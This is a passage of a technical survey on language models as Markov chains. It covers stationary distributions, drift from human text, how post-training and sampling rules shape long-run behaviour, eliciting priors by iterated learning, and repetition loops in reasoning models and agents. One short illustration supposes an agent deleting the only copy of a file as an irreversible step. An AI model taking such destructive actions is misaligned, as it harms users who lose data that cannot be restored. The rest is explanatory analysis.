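Newer sampling rules also set some token probabilities to zero. *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) describes two of them. Min-p sampling drops tokens whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely token's, and ε-sampling (its ε is a different quantity) drops tokens whose probability doesn't exceed a fixed threshold. *The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026) classes all the discarded tokens as unreachable in that context. A user can still type them, so a prompt may put the model in a window that it could never have produced and can never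 return to.

Truncation breaks an assumption of the proof, but the conclusion may still hold. The chain's distribution still becomes independent of the prompt over time if the remaining transitions leave a single recurrent class and that class is aperiodic. A finite chain always has at least one recurrent class and can have many. Nobody knows how many a large model has under a given sampling rule.

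Truncation can reverse whether generated text eventually ends. *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding* (2020) constructs a model that always ranks the end-of-sequence token last but gives it enough probability that every text ends when sampling from the full distribution. Under any rule that always drops the last-ranked token, no text ends. The example is artificial, but it shows that a small truncation does not always have a small long-run effect.

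Computer arithmetic can also turn small probabilities into zeros. The usual 32-bit format rounds numbers below about 10^−45 to zero, so the machine may be unable to generate a token that the formula allows.

The theorem also assumes that the run never stops and that the whole prompt eventually leaves the context window. But as the previous section explained, most sessions end early, and some products never drop the system instructions.

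### One long run or many runs

So far "ergodic" has meant that the chain converges to the same distribution from every start. This describes many runs together. If a thousand runs start from one prompt and a thousand from another, the two groups will eventually contain the same mixture of texts, apart from chance variation. "Ergodic" is also commonly used to mean that the share of time a single run spends in each state approaches that state's stationary probability.

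*Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) gives both results for n-gram models, which predict each token from a fixed number of preceding ones and so form the same kind of chain. It assumes that the chain is aperiodic, but the result about the long-run share of time spent in each state doesn't need this. The Ehrenfest urns, for example, are periodic and never converge, but their long-run share of time in each state still matches the stationary distribution.

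The two meanings of "ergodic" can also give different answers for a model that stops. *Locally Typical Sampling* (2022) calls a language process ergodic if one sufficiently long sample is enough to determine its statistical properties. By that definition, a process with an absorbing end token isn't ergodic, because the sample adds no new information after the text ends. But if every run is certain to end, the chain converges to the same distribution from every start, with all the probability on the end token.

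The four-state conversation from the first section fails both tests. From a normal start, 20% of runs end up stuck, but the long-run share of time spent stuck is 100% in those runs and 0% in runs that finish.

Anyone making a claim about long-run conduct therefore has to specify which average they mean. A company that wants to know how many of its 10,000 chats are going badly at turn 500 needs the average at that turn over runs that start from its customers' prompts. Someone who leaves one agent running for a year needs the average over time within that run. Tests on many separate sessions estimate the first average. They also estimate the second if the chain has a single recurrent class, the tested sessions have run long enough to converge, and the agent's run is much longer than the mixing time.

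Suppose a model is either careful or careless and has a one-in-a-million chance of switching on each turn. The chain is ergodic in both senses, and its stationary distribution is half careful and half careless. But a session that starts careful has a 99.9% chance of being careful at turn 1,000. A developer who tested many sessions, half of them starting in each condition, would correctly find 50% of them careless. A single session would be careless about half the time only if it ran for many millions of turns.

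If a chain satisfies the theorem's premises, a run that never stops will write every text that fits in the window, each infinitely many times. Such a model will therefore eventually write something terrible, however well behaved it is. Models differ in how often they do this and how long it takes.

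## How far training fixes long-run behaviour

A claim that training fixes a model's long-run behavior can mean that the finished weights fix it, that the training text fixes it, or that a model with a low training loss must end up behaving much like its training text. (The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next.)

The claim about the weights is true of a closed loop, in which the model's output is the only new input. Given a sampling rule and a prompt, the weights determine the probability of everything that follows, though this would be equally true if the weights were random.

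The claim about the training text would be more useful, because people can read the text. Zekri and colleagues made a version of this claim in 2024, suggesting that the stationary distribution captures how often tokens occurred in pre-training. Their tiny model of zeros and ones fits this, since its stationary distribution was nearly uniform over the windows in its training string.

### A model that matches its source

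The claim about the text can be proved in one favourable case. Suppose the training text comes from a stationary source, meaning that a given string is equally likely to occur at every position in the stream. Let μ(w) be the probability that K consecutive tokens from the source form the string w, where K is the length of the model's window. Suppose also that, after every window the source can produce, the model gives each next token the same probability as the source does.

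Now start the model from a window drawn from μ and let it write one token x. The old window and the new token make a string of K + 1 tokens, with probability

μ(w) × p(x | w) = the probability that the source produces w followed by x.

The model then drops the oldest token and keeps the last K. Since the source is stationary, the last K tokens of such a string have the same distribution as the first K, which is μ. The step leaves μ unchanged, so μ is a stationary distribution of the model's chain.

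Even if the source has a longer memory than the model, the model will still reproduce the frequency of every string of up to K + 1 tokens, but it may get longer patterns wrong.

The argument needs all of the following:

- The source is stationary.
- The model matches it after every window the source produces, rather than on average.
- The program samples at temperature 1 and cuts out no tokens.
- The loop is closed, and the oldest token drops out at each step.
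- For runs from every prompt to converge to μ, the chain also has to be ergodic, as in the previous section.

Real training text isn't stationary, because it consists of documents that begin and end, and the tenth page of a report differs from the first. Joining randomly chosen documents end to end, with a marker between them, can make a stationary stream. A model that matched this stream would keep finishing one document and starting an unrelated one, so its stationary distribution would describe a mix of many documents. But someone who runs an agent for a month wants to know about a single very long document. Few documents reach even a million tokens, and the training text may contain no example of one as long as the agent's.

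A second difficulty is that the source determines nothing about windows it never produces. The tiny model's odd-or-even rule shows how much this matters. A training string that runs 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0 and so on contains only the windows 100, 001, 011 and 110. Suppose a model breaks the rule 1% of the time after these. Each break moves it to one of the four windows it never saw (000, 111, 010 and 101), and each break there moves it back. The long-run split between the two groups therefore depends on how often the model breaks the rule in the windows it never saw. These are calculations for an invented model:

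| Chance of breaking the rule in unseen windows | Training loss | Long-run share of time in training windows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.010 | 98% |
| 1% | 0.010 | 50% |
| 0.01% | 0.010 | 1% |

The training string can't distinguish these models, and lowering the loss doesn't necessarily help. A model that broke the rule one time in a million in every window would still spend half its time outside the training windows, although each visit would last much longer. The model that Zekri and colleagues trained favoured its training windows, so it must have left other windows more readily than it entered them, which the training string didn't require.

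### Small errors, large effects

Errors in windows the model has seen can matter just as much. Suppose that on each turn a model switches from good conduct to bad with probability a, and from bad to good with probability b. In the long run it switches equally often in each direction, so it spends a/(a + b) of its turns in bad conduct. If both probabilities are 0.001, that share is 50%. If b falls to 0.0001, the share rises to about 91%, even though b has changed by only 0.0009.

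The change takes a long time to show. Here is the chance that a run which started well is bad at a given turn:

| Turn | b = 0.001 | b = 0.0001 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 9.1% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 43% | 61% |
| 10,000 | 50% | 91% |

A standard kind of perturbation bound shows what governs the size of the effect. Let π be the source's stationary distribution and π′ the model's. For each state, take the distance between the source's next-step probabilities and the model's, and average these distances over states in proportion to how often the source visits them. Call the result δ. Let τ be the largest distance between the model's next-step probabilities from any two states. Then

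distance between π and π′ ≤ δ / (1 − τ).

The bound follows from applying one step of the model's chain to π. This step moves π by at most δ, because the source's own step would leave π unchanged. It also shrinks the gap between π and π′ to at most τ times its size. The gap is therefore at most δ plus τ times itself, and rearranging shows that it is at most δ/(1 − τ). In the good-and-bad example, δ is 0.00045 and 1 − τ is 0.0011, so the bound is 0.41, which is exactly the change from 50% to 91%.

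Two context windows usually have no successor in common, so τ is 1 for a single token and the bound gives no information. It can still be useful over blocks of m tokens. The error in a block is at most mδ, and if m is large enough for τ over the block to fall to one half, the long-run error is at most 2mδ. For m = 1,000, keeping this bound to 10% requires δ to be at most 0.00005. A loss within about 0.000000005 of the lowest possible value would guarantee this. Nobody can check whether a model is that close, because the lowest possible loss depends on how unpredictable human text is, and that isn't known.

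A model's errors in states that the source seldom visits can do the most damage. Suppose the source enters bad conduct with probability 0.00001 per step and leaves it with probability 0.001, so that about 1% of its text is bad. The model matches the source except that it leaves bad conduct with probability 0.000001. Its loss is only about 0.00006 per step higher, because the loss weights each state by how often it occurs in the training text. Yet in the long run the model behaves badly 91% of the time, because the error makes bad conduct so hard to leave.

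Meyer (1994), in *Sensitivity of the Stationary Distribution of a Markov Chain*, calls it well known that a chain of moderate size is sensitive to small changes if its second eigenvalue is close to 1, which is also the sign of slow mixing. Thiede, Van Koten and Weare (2014) found in *Sharp entrywise perturbation bounds for Markov chains* that, for many chains of practical interest, changes to some entries of the matrix have extreme effects while changes to others have almost none. Their method identifies the sensitive entries, but it takes as much computation as finding the stationary distribution, so nobody could apply it to the full window chain of a language model.

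### Drift in real models

Measurements show that generated text moves away from human text, even over short runs. Theory alone doesn't establish this, because small errors in a chain's transition probabilities can greatly change its long-run behaviour, but a trained model's errors might happen not to.

In *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019) compared a model's uncertainty about human text with its uncertainty about its own text, expressing both as an effective number of plausible next words. For OpenAI's GPT-2, this number rose from 23.7 on human text to 61.2 in long generations. For a smaller model of the same general design, it rose only from 28.1 to 34.7.

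They also gave a general limit on what a low loss can guarantee. If the loss is ε above the lowest possible value, the probability of any event in a text of T tokens can be wrong by up to √(2Tε). With ε = 0.001, this reaches 1 at 500 tokens, and for longer texts the bound allows any probability.

Making models larger has not solved this problem for ordinary text. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) gave base models, which have had no training as assistants, 128 tokens of human text and let them write up to 1,024 more. They tested four model families, with sizes up to about 70 billion parameters. The models' uncertainty grew as they wrote, while their loss on human text stayed flat or fell slightly. The fitted trends imply that making a model ten times larger shrinks the gap between the two by only about 11% on Wikipedia articles and stories, but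 by roughly half on code.

Cao and colleagues attribute this to rare tokens. In their simplified model, a generator that writes a token it saw only once in training produces faulty text for as long as that token is in its context. Natural text has so many rare words that more training data hardly reduces the chance of writing one. Code has fewer, which fits its faster improvement, though the evidence covers only three datasets. As in the calculation above, states with almost no weight in the training loss affect everything that comes after them. A run of 1,024 tokens shows that the chain leaves the distribution of human text early, but not where it settles.

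### What post-training changes

The chatbots that people use have also gone through post-training, in which developers fine-tune a base model on example dialogues and then reward outputs that people or automatic checks prefer. The matching argument does not apply to training on rewards, because there is no source whose frequencies the model is supposed to match. If two replies are equally common in human text but one earns a slightly higher reward, a model that maximises reward will always give that one.

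Post-training has a large effect on single steps. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) measured the effective number of choices per token in Meta's Llama models, using 50 samples for each prompt. Post-training cut this number by a factor of two to five overall, and at the start of a reply it could fall from 12 to 1.2. Cao and colleagues found that instruction tuning lowered uncertainty and raised the loss on human text. The tuning left the largest models less uncertain than human text warrants. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) found that base models predicted human responses better than their post-trained versions in almost every case.

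The direction of drift also seems to depend on more than the model's weights. Yang and colleagues found that the number of choices usually falls as a text grows, even in base models, but Cao and colleagues found that uncertainty rises. Yang and colleagues used top-p sampling with p = 0.9, which removes the rare tokens that Cao and colleagues blame for the rise. This is a likely explanation for the difference, but the two groups also used different tasks, and neither isolated the cause.

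Post-training may change less than these figures suggest. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) found that base and post-trained models ranked the same token first at most positions. The differences were mainly in stylistic words and safety disclaimers, and they mattered most near the start of a reply. Yang and colleagues found that a base model's range of choices also narrows quickly if someone starts its answer with a few words in an assistant's style. They suggest that post-training mostly steers the model onto paths it already had.

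Even if post-training mainly alters a few choices at the start of a reply, its long-run effect could be large. A Markov chain's long-run behaviour can be sensitive to a few transition probabilities, and in a dialogue the altered choices recur with every reply. Nobody has compared the stationary distributions of a large model before and after post-training. The measurements of what post-training changes all come from models that are now old.

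### When a prior does fix the outcome

Iterated learning is a well-studied kind of chain in which each learner sees some data, forms a hypothesis about what produced them, and produces new data for the next learner. The biases that learners start with determine where the chain ends up. Linguists use iterated learning to model how languages change from one generation to the next.

Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, studied chains of Bayesian learners in which each learns from data produced by the previous one. Each learner starts with a prior probability P(h) for every hypothesis h. After seeing data d, it updates this to a posterior probability P(h | d), proportional to P(d | h) × P(h). If every learner samples a hypothesis from its posterior, the distribution over hypotheses converges to the prior, whatever data the first learner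 saw.

The proof resembles the one for a matching source. Suppose a learner's hypothesis is drawn from the prior. The data that learner produces then have marginal probability P(d), and the chance that the next learner picks h is the sum over d of P(h | d) × P(d). By Bayes' rule, each term equals P(d | h) × P(h). Since the probabilities P(d | h) add up to one over all d, the sum is P(h), so the prior is stationary.

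All the learners must have the same prior, be right about how hypotheses produce data, and sample from the posterior. The chain must also be ergodic, so it can't have two or more absorbing hypotheses.

Much changes if learners choose the most probable hypothesis instead of sampling. Griffiths and Kalish work through a case with two languages that agree about some objects and disagree about others. Each learner sees one object and hears what a speaker says about it. Suppose that the languages agree half the time, that speakers make mistakes 5% of the time and that the prior for the first language is 60%. Their formulas then give these results:

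| How learners choose | Long-run share of the first language |
| --- | --- |
| Sample from the posterior | 60% |
| Take the most probable hypothesis | 95% |

Under the second rule, the share would be 95% for any prior between 50% and 95%. The prior affects only which language is more common, while the size of its majority depends on the error rate and the overlap between the languages.

People behave roughly as the theorem predicts in some experiments. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) describes one in which people learned a relationship between two quantities from the previous person's answers. The paper reports that their answers converged on a positive linear relationship within one to four generations, whatever relationship the first person was shown.

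### Reading out a model's priors

If a language model were a learner of this kind, running it in a loop would reveal its priors. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, tried this with GPT-4. In one task, they gave it a man's current age and asked how long he would live. A program then drew a random age between 1 and the predicted lifespan to use in the next round. For each task, they ran 100 chains of 12 rounds at temperature 1.

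Most chains settled quickly. Zhu and Griffiths estimated that the chains for lifespans took two rounds and those for film takings took eleven. The resulting distributions looked broadly like those from human experiments. In a task about genes and proteins, they also tested whether the prior they had recovered could predict GPT-4's answers to new questions. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with those answers, barely above the 0.85 for a prior that treats all causal strengths as equally likely. When the protein suppressed the gene, the recovered prior's correlation was 0.79, compared with 0.72 for the other prior, though its average error was slightly larger.

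The most doubtful result concerns coins. GPT-4 received the number of heads in ten flips and predicted the number in the next hundred. A program used the answer to simulate ten more flips, and the cycle repeated. These chains drifted towards all heads or all tails. Interpreted as a prior, this would mean that GPT-4 assigns the highest probability to completely biased coins.

Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, offered a simpler explanation of the U-shaped distribution. If the model repeats the proportion it has seen, it predicts 70 heads in a hundred flips after seeing seven in ten. The next ten flips then average seven heads, but the number varies. Once all ten come out heads or all ten come out tails, the model predicts the same result for ever. These two outcomes are absorbing states, and a chain that starts with seven heads has a 70% probability of ending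 in all heads. The loop would then produce the U-shaped distribution whatever the model believes about coins, so the distribution would not be evidence of such a belief.

Cui and Yu varied the starting point, because a chain that samples from a posterior should reach the same final distribution wherever it starts. GPT-4o mini's final distribution depended on the starting point exactly as it would if the model were repeating the proportion of heads. The starting point made no difference for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B, and none of them ended at the extremes. GPT-4o always ended at all heads because it avoided predicting zero heads, which left all heads as the only absorbing state. On lifespans, the starting point made no difference for any of the six models in the study. Cui and Yu didn't test the original GPT-4, so their findings cast doubt on its coin result but don't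 refute it.

Independence from the starting point also doesn't show that a chain has converged to the learner's prior. Chains of learners who always choose the most probable hypothesis lose their dependence on the starting point too, but they can settle on a hypothesis 95% of the time when its prior probability is 60%. The forecasts that Zhu and Griffiths drew from GPT-4 have a similar weakness. They gave GPT-4 the year of a first milestone, prompted it for the year superhuman AI would follow, then drew a new milestone year at random between 2024 and the answer, and repeated the process. The median answer settled at 2042. But a model that had no prior over dates and always added nine years to the given year would also produce answers that settle around an average of 2042. The theorem applies only if GPT-4 assigns equal probability to the first milestone falling in each year between 2024 and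 the arrival of superhuman AI, which is hard to believe.

Later papers make weaker claims about the chain or don't use one. In *Structured Inference with Large Language Gibbs*, Choi, Gouk and Whitammer (2026) have a model fill in several variables, such as a cat's age, breed and coat, then repeatedly redraw one variable at a time given the others. As with full sampling, the chain has a single stationary distribution if the probabilities are positive, even if the model's answers contradict one another. They describe this distribution as a compromise between those answers. It can change if the program redraws the variables in a fixed order instead of a random one, so the model's weights alone don't determine it.

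Llama 3.1 8B was also asked for random whole numbers from 0 to 99. The base model's chain came closer to an even spread than separate requests did. The instruction-tuned version's biases carried over into its chain.

Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, used the probabilities of single answers instead of a loop. They showed small models random letters and asked which shift of the alphabet had produced them, a question with no right answer. Google's Gemma 3 4B strongly favoured one small shift, perhaps because the traditional Caesar cipher uses a shift of three, while Llama 3.2 3B spread its answers more widely. Cheng and colleagues treat the prior as a summary of the model's answers and don't assume that the model uses Bayes' rule. Using single answers avoids the false priors a loop can create, but it measures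 preferences at one step, which don't determine long-run behaviour.

An ordinary conversation also differs from iterated learning because a model that continues its own text can see thousands of its earlier tokens. Each round of these experiments discards everything except the latest number, so the prior applies afresh every time. If the model uses its earlier tokens as evidence about what kind of text it is writing, it should assign increasing probability to its first hypothesis, and the pull back towards the prior should keep weakening while the early text stays in the window.

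## States a model cannot leave and states it seldom leaves

A run may get stuck when its earlier text makes it increasingly likely to continue in the same way. Whether it stays stuck permanently depends on its chance of leaving at each step, which can be zero, small but steady, or shrinking.

### Exits with probability zero

The most familiar absorbing state is the end of a text. In *The magnitude of categories of texts enriched by language models* (2025), an extra symbol marks the end, and the chain stays on it with probability one "by convention". This convention describes the program that runs the model. The network would still assign probabilities to a next token, and a program that ignored the end token would probably get the start of an unrelated document.

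Greedy decoding creates permanent loops when the oldest token drops out of the context window at each step. Nardo's window full of zeros, for example, never changes if the network ranks zero as the most likely next token. A repeating three-token phrase gives a cycle of three windows, which is a recurrent class rather than a single absorbing state. Every greedy run of this kind that never stops must end in a cycle, because there are finitely many windows and each one determines the next.

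The argument allows extremely long cycles, but the observed ones are short. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, had GPT-2 continue 40 prompts greedily for 320 tokens. Of these runs, 37 ended in a loop, and the median loop was 23 tokens long. GPT-2's window holds 1,024 tokens, so the context was still growing when the runs stopped, and a later repetition could in principle have changed the top-ranked token and ended the loop.

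Top-p sampling can also remove every way out, as it did in the invented chain of zeros and ones. Chen and Wang (2026) prove in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* that, when p is above one half, top-p sampling keeps only the loop's next token if and only if that token has a probability of at least p. If the next token meets this threshold at every position of the loop from some repetition onwards, the run never leaves the loop.

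An agent can also make an irreversible change to the world. Suppose it deletes the only copy of a file. If the state includes the computer's files, the run can still pass through many states afterwards, but the file is missing from all of them, so together they form a set that the chain never leaves. Softmax gives every token a positive probability, but no token restores the data. If someone had kept a backup, the chain could leave the set, so whether an action is absorbing depends on the world outside the model.

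### Nardo's looser definition

Nardo, who introduced the distinction between static and dynamic GPT, called a state absorbing if a model is very likely to stay in it. The window of 2,048 zeros was one example. Another was a page that repeats "the dog and", which Nardo called a periodic orbit. A third was a page of random zeros and ones. The next digit is roughly a coin toss, but either digit gives another page of random digits. Nardo called such a collection of pages an absorbing class and conjectured that a chatbot's hidden bad characters form such classes, which the next section examines.

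A class is absorbing under Nardo's definition if each move from a page inside it to a page outside has a probability near zero. This condition is too weak because many unlikely moves can add up to a likely exit. For example, a model that could leave through 5,000 different tokens, each with a probability of 0.0001, would leave half the time. The definition should instead require the total probability of leaving to be near zero.

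Readers also disagreed about the random digits. One argued that patterns would arise by chance and the model would continue them, so the page would drift towards order. Another replied that order disappears more easily than it emerges. That is true of coin tosses, but a language model might treat a chance run of zeros as a pattern, and the answer depends on how readily it does so.

Another reader objected that softmax gives every token a positive probability, so strictly absorbing states don't exist. This is correct for sampling from the full vocabulary. It leaves Nardo's looser notion standing, but not the lemma Nardo attached to it, which held that a state kept with a probability near 1 for one step is kept with a probability near 1 for any number of steps. Here is the chance of having stayed throughout:

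| Chance of staying, per step | After 1,000 steps | After 10,000 steps | After 1,000,000 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.999 | 37% | 0.005% | practically 0 |
| 0.999999 | 99.9% | 99% | 37% |
| exactly 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A run that has left may come back, but the lemma gives no reason to expect that. If the chance of leaving is at most ε per step, then the chance of having left within n steps is at most nε. This is weaker than the lemma, but it makes the lemma a good approximation for runs much shorter than 1/ε steps.

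### Long stays that end

A set of states is metastable if a process stays in it for a very long time but eventually leaves. In one continuation that Farid sampled from GPT-2 at temperature 0.55, the text entered two loops, stayed in each for more than a hundred tokens, and left both.

A quasi-stationary distribution can describe a long but temporary stay in a set of states. It is a probability distribution over the states in the set that stays the same after another step, counting only the runs that haven't left. An ordinary stationary distribution can't describe such a stay, because probability leaks out of the set in the long run.

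The four-state conversation model from the first section has a quasi-stationary distribution, in which 87.3% of unfinished conversations are normal and 12.7% are strained. On the next turn, 5% of the normal conversations and 10% of the strained ones end, which is 5.6% of the total. The conversations that continue have the same 87.3 to 12.7 split. Whichever of the two states they start in, unfinished conversations come close to this split within about ten turns, and from then on about 5.6% of those remaining end each turn.

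Conversations that keep going also approach the quasi-stationary distribution, so their opening eventually stops affecting how they end. The chance of ending stuck is 20% from a normal start and 40% from a strained one, but among conversations still going after about ten turns, it is about 22.5% in both groups. The difference between the openings comes almost entirely from conversations that ended early.

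This example is only weakly metastable, because the process takes about ten turns to settle and about eighteen to leave. In a strongly metastable set, the process settles long before it leaves. When it will leave is then almost unpredictable, because its chance of leaving on the next turn doesn't depend on how long it has stayed.

### Exits that shrink

When the transcript keeps growing, the chance of leaving can change with every step. Suppose a run leaves at step n with probability 1/n², starting from n = 2. The chance that it is still there after step N is

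(1 − 1/4) × (1 − 1/9) × ... × (1 − 1/N²) = (N + 1)/(2N).

Each factor equals (n − 1)(n + 1)/n², so most of the terms in the product cancel. As N grows, the product approaches 1/2, so half of all runs never leave the state, even though they could leave at any step.

If the chance of leaving at step n is 1/n instead, starting from step 2, the chance of still being in the state after step N is 1/2 × 2/3 × ... × (N − 1)/N, which is 1/N. This approaches zero as N grows, so a run eventually leaves with probability 1. But the average stay is infinite, because a few runs stay extremely long.

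Neither process has an absorbing state, because each step leads to a new state, "still there after n steps", and the run never returns to an earlier one. Even so, in the first process the chance of leaving falls fast enough that half the runs never leave.

If every exit chance is below one, the probability of never leaving is positive exactly when the exit chances add up to a finite number. Chen and Wang prove this by taking logarithms. For x between 0 and 1/2, −ln(1 − x) lies between x and 2x, so the logarithm of the probability of never leaving is finite exactly when the sum of the exit chances is. For example, exit chances of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, ... add up to about 0.64, while the sum of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, ... grows without limit.

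A model with a fixed context window cannot fall into this kind of trap if it samples from its full vocabulary. There are finitely many possible windows, so the chance of leaving at each step has a positive minimum, and the sum of these chances over infinitely many steps is infinite.

Kirchner and collaborators overlooked this condition in the first version of "semiotic physics". Their Proposition 1 held that the probability of a sequence of tokens falls to zero as the sequence gets longer. One reader gave the counterexample of a coin that always lands on 0. Another pointed out that softmax can't produce such a coin, but that the proof still fails if the context can grow without limit. The chance of another 0 after n zeros might be 1 − 1/n^1.001, in which case the endless string of zeros has a positive probability. (The example is only just valid. The exit chances from n = 2 onwards add up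 to about 1,000, so the probability of never leaving is about 10^−434.)

In February 2023, after a further complaint, Kirchner added the condition that, for some fixed ε above zero, all but finitely many tokens have a probability of at most 1 − ε. A sequence of B tokens then has a probability of at most about (1 − ε)^B, which does approach zero as B grows. The revised proposition is true, but its condition excludes the case of interest. Kirchner concedes in the revised post that a model in a very strong loop may violate the condition.

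A reply in the discussion suggested that the limited precision of computers guarantees such an ε, provided that probabilities never round up to 1. But Chen and Wang found exit chances for single tokens as low as 1.9 × 10^−13, at which the usual 32-bit format would round the probability of the repeated token to exactly 1.

### How loops strengthen

Kirchner's post also demonstrates a self-reinforcing loop on a small scale. An early OpenAI model, ada, generated coin flips as a string of zeros and ones, with the probability of every other token set to zero. The sequences ended in 0 much more often than in 1. Any given sequence of 20 fair coin flips has a probability of about one in a million, and each further flip halves it. Ada's most likely sequence was all zeros, and its probability fell far more slowly, because after four or five identical flips the model predicted the same again with near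 certainty. The number of flips was limited, so the demonstration can't show whether any chance of leaving the loop shrinks fast enough to trap a run for ever.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, measured the same effect in ordinary sentences. They trained a 750-million-parameter model on Wikipedia articles, fed it sentences repeated up to 100 times and recorded the probability of each token. A single earlier copy raised the probability of more than 90% of tokens. Further copies raised it almost without exception until it levelled off. Even strings of random words became more probable with repetition, although the probability rose faster and higher for sentences that were more likely at the start. In the human-written training text, only about 0.02% of sentences repeat the one before.

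If the probability levels off below 1, the chance of leaving has a floor and every run gets out in the end. Farid works out what other growth patterns would do. At low temperature, the chance of leaving a loop during one repetition is roughly proportional to e^(−Δ/T), where T is the temperature and Δ is the smallest gap between the raw score of a loop token and that of its best rival. There are then three cases:

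- If the gap grows by a fixed amount with each repetition, the exit chances have a finite sum at every temperature, and some runs never leave.
- If the gap after c repetitions grows like γ ln c, the exit chance is proportional to c^(−γ/T). At T = γ this behaves like 1/n and every run leaves. At T = γ/2 it behaves like 1/n² and some runs never do.
- If the gap levels off, every run leaves at any positive temperature.

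In GPT-2's loops, the median gap rose from 0.36 in the second repetition to 2.33 in the sixth and 3.63 in the twentieth, and Farid concludes that real loops belong to the third case. Chen and Wang followed eleven newer models for up to 200 repetitions and found that most of the curves were still rising slowly at the end. Neither measurement can show what would happen after a million repetitions, but in practice both the raw scores and the context window are bounded.

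A model can still repeat a passage for a very long time before it leaves the loop. After 200 repetitions, the typical chance of leaving on each repetition was about 10% for Llama-3.2-3B but only about 0.016% for Qwen3-8B. At that rate, Qwen would repeat the passage about 6,300 more times on average.

Farid's formula also shows that the temperature needed to escape falls as more repetitions are allowed. With a gap of 3.6 and a single rival token, an even chance of escape within 20 repetitions requires a temperature of about 1.07. If 1,000 repetitions are allowed, a temperature of about 0.5 gives the same chance.

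### Loops in reasoning models and agents

Looping became less severe as models and training data improved, then returned with reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, tested open models on a school mathematics contest. They counted a response as looping if a 30-token string appeared at least 20 times. Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, built a set of 700 problems to provoke loops, such as long division and the Tower of Hanoi. Chen and Wang looked for passages repeated at least five times in a row, in prose and in structured output such as tables and lists.

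*DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses a much looser definition for agents, in which a run loops if the agent even once repeats an earlier tool call and gets the same result.

| Study | Model | Task | Share that loop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pipis and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | Contest mathematics, low temperature | 76% |
| | The same, 32B | The same | 37% |
| Duan and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | Problems that provoke loops | 62% |
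| | Claude Opus 4.1, with thinking | The same | 5% |
| Chen and Wang | Qwen3-4B | Structured output | 21% |
| | The same | Prose | 0% |
| Chen, Singh and colleagues | Qwen3-8B agent | Tool use, full history | 29% |
| | The same | Tool use, summarised history | 57% |

The studies' definitions differ too much to compare rates between them, but each study shows that the rate depends strongly on the task and settings. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025, never looped on the two standard benchmarks that Duan and colleagues used for comparison.

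Pipis and colleagues attribute looping to errors in learning, mainly because small models loop far more than the larger models they learned to imitate. Under greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses and its teacher, QwQ-32B, in 4%. The small model looped on 51% of the hardest problems and 13% of the easiest.

Experiments reproduced one mechanism for looping in small networks that had to find a path through a graph. At a junction, the training examples take the correct branch 70% of the time and return to the start 30% of the time. A network that can't distinguish the correct branch from four others spreads the 70% evenly, giving each branch 14%, so returning to the start is the most probable single move at 30%. Greedy decoding therefore goes back every time, although the network gives a total probability of 70% to moving on. A second mechanism can cause looping even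 when the choice isn't hard. The networks made small errors in favour of certain branches and repeated them on later visits, so greedy decoding kept trying the same one or two paths.

Something similar seems to precede loops in real reasoning. Duan and colleagues found that models often circle around the same ideas in different words before they start to repeat themselves exactly. Once the exact repetition begins, the uncertainty about the next token drops abruptly towards zero. (When models repeatedly paraphrase a text, whole texts can alternate in a cycle, which a later section covers.)

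In a run of limited length, it makes little difference whether a model cannot leave a loop or is just unlikely to. Under top-p sampling with p = 0.9, between 71% and 100% of Chen and Wang's test passages had no exit from the loop during the last ten repetitions, while under full sampling every passage had one. Yet in 360 structured outputs of up to 3,000 tokens, Qwen3-4B looped to the limit 59 times with its usual truncation and 53 times without any, both at temperature 0.6. At temperature 1 without truncation, it did so 24 times.

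In a text loop, repeated passages in the context make the next repetition more likely. Chen, Singh and colleagues found the reverse for an agent's tool calls. Qwen3-8B repeated its latest call 3.3% of the time when the call and its result were in the context, and 48.8% of the time when the researchers deleted that record. Summarising the history to save space therefore makes these loops more common, although the record alone doesn't prevent them, as the 29% with full history shows.

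### Getting out

A remedy can make loops rarer or easier to leave. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026), which studies models shrunk by removing weights, gives a bound that separates these two effects. The chance of a long loop is at most the chance of entering one times ρ^ℓ, where ρ is the probability of staying in the loop for another step and ℓ is the number of steps that count as long. For ℓ = 100, lowering ρ from 0.99 to 0.95 cuts ρ^ℓ from 37% to 0.6%. A modest increase in the chance of leaving can therefore lower this bound more than a large reduction in the chance of entering.

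Raising the temperature makes a model more likely to leave a state it seldom leaves, but Pipis and colleagues call this a stopgap because it does not fix the model's learning errors. In their graph task at temperature 1, the trained network needed 67 steps on average, while a perfect learner would need 25.

Repetition penalties, which lower the scores of tokens that would extend a repetition, work reliably only if they can outgrow the model's preference for the loop. Chen and Wang found that DRY, a popular penalty that grows with the length of the repeated passage, can fail to meet this condition. To protect formatting, DRY restarts its count at line breaks, colons, quotation marks and asterisks, which caps the penalty in lists and tables. Chen and Wang added a term that grows with the number of repetitions instead. In 1,800 structured outputs from five models, the number of loops that ran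 to the length limit fell from 150 to zero. However, DRY also penalizes repetition that users request, with or without the added term. When users asked for a text several times over, success fell from above 90% to about 10% in both cases.

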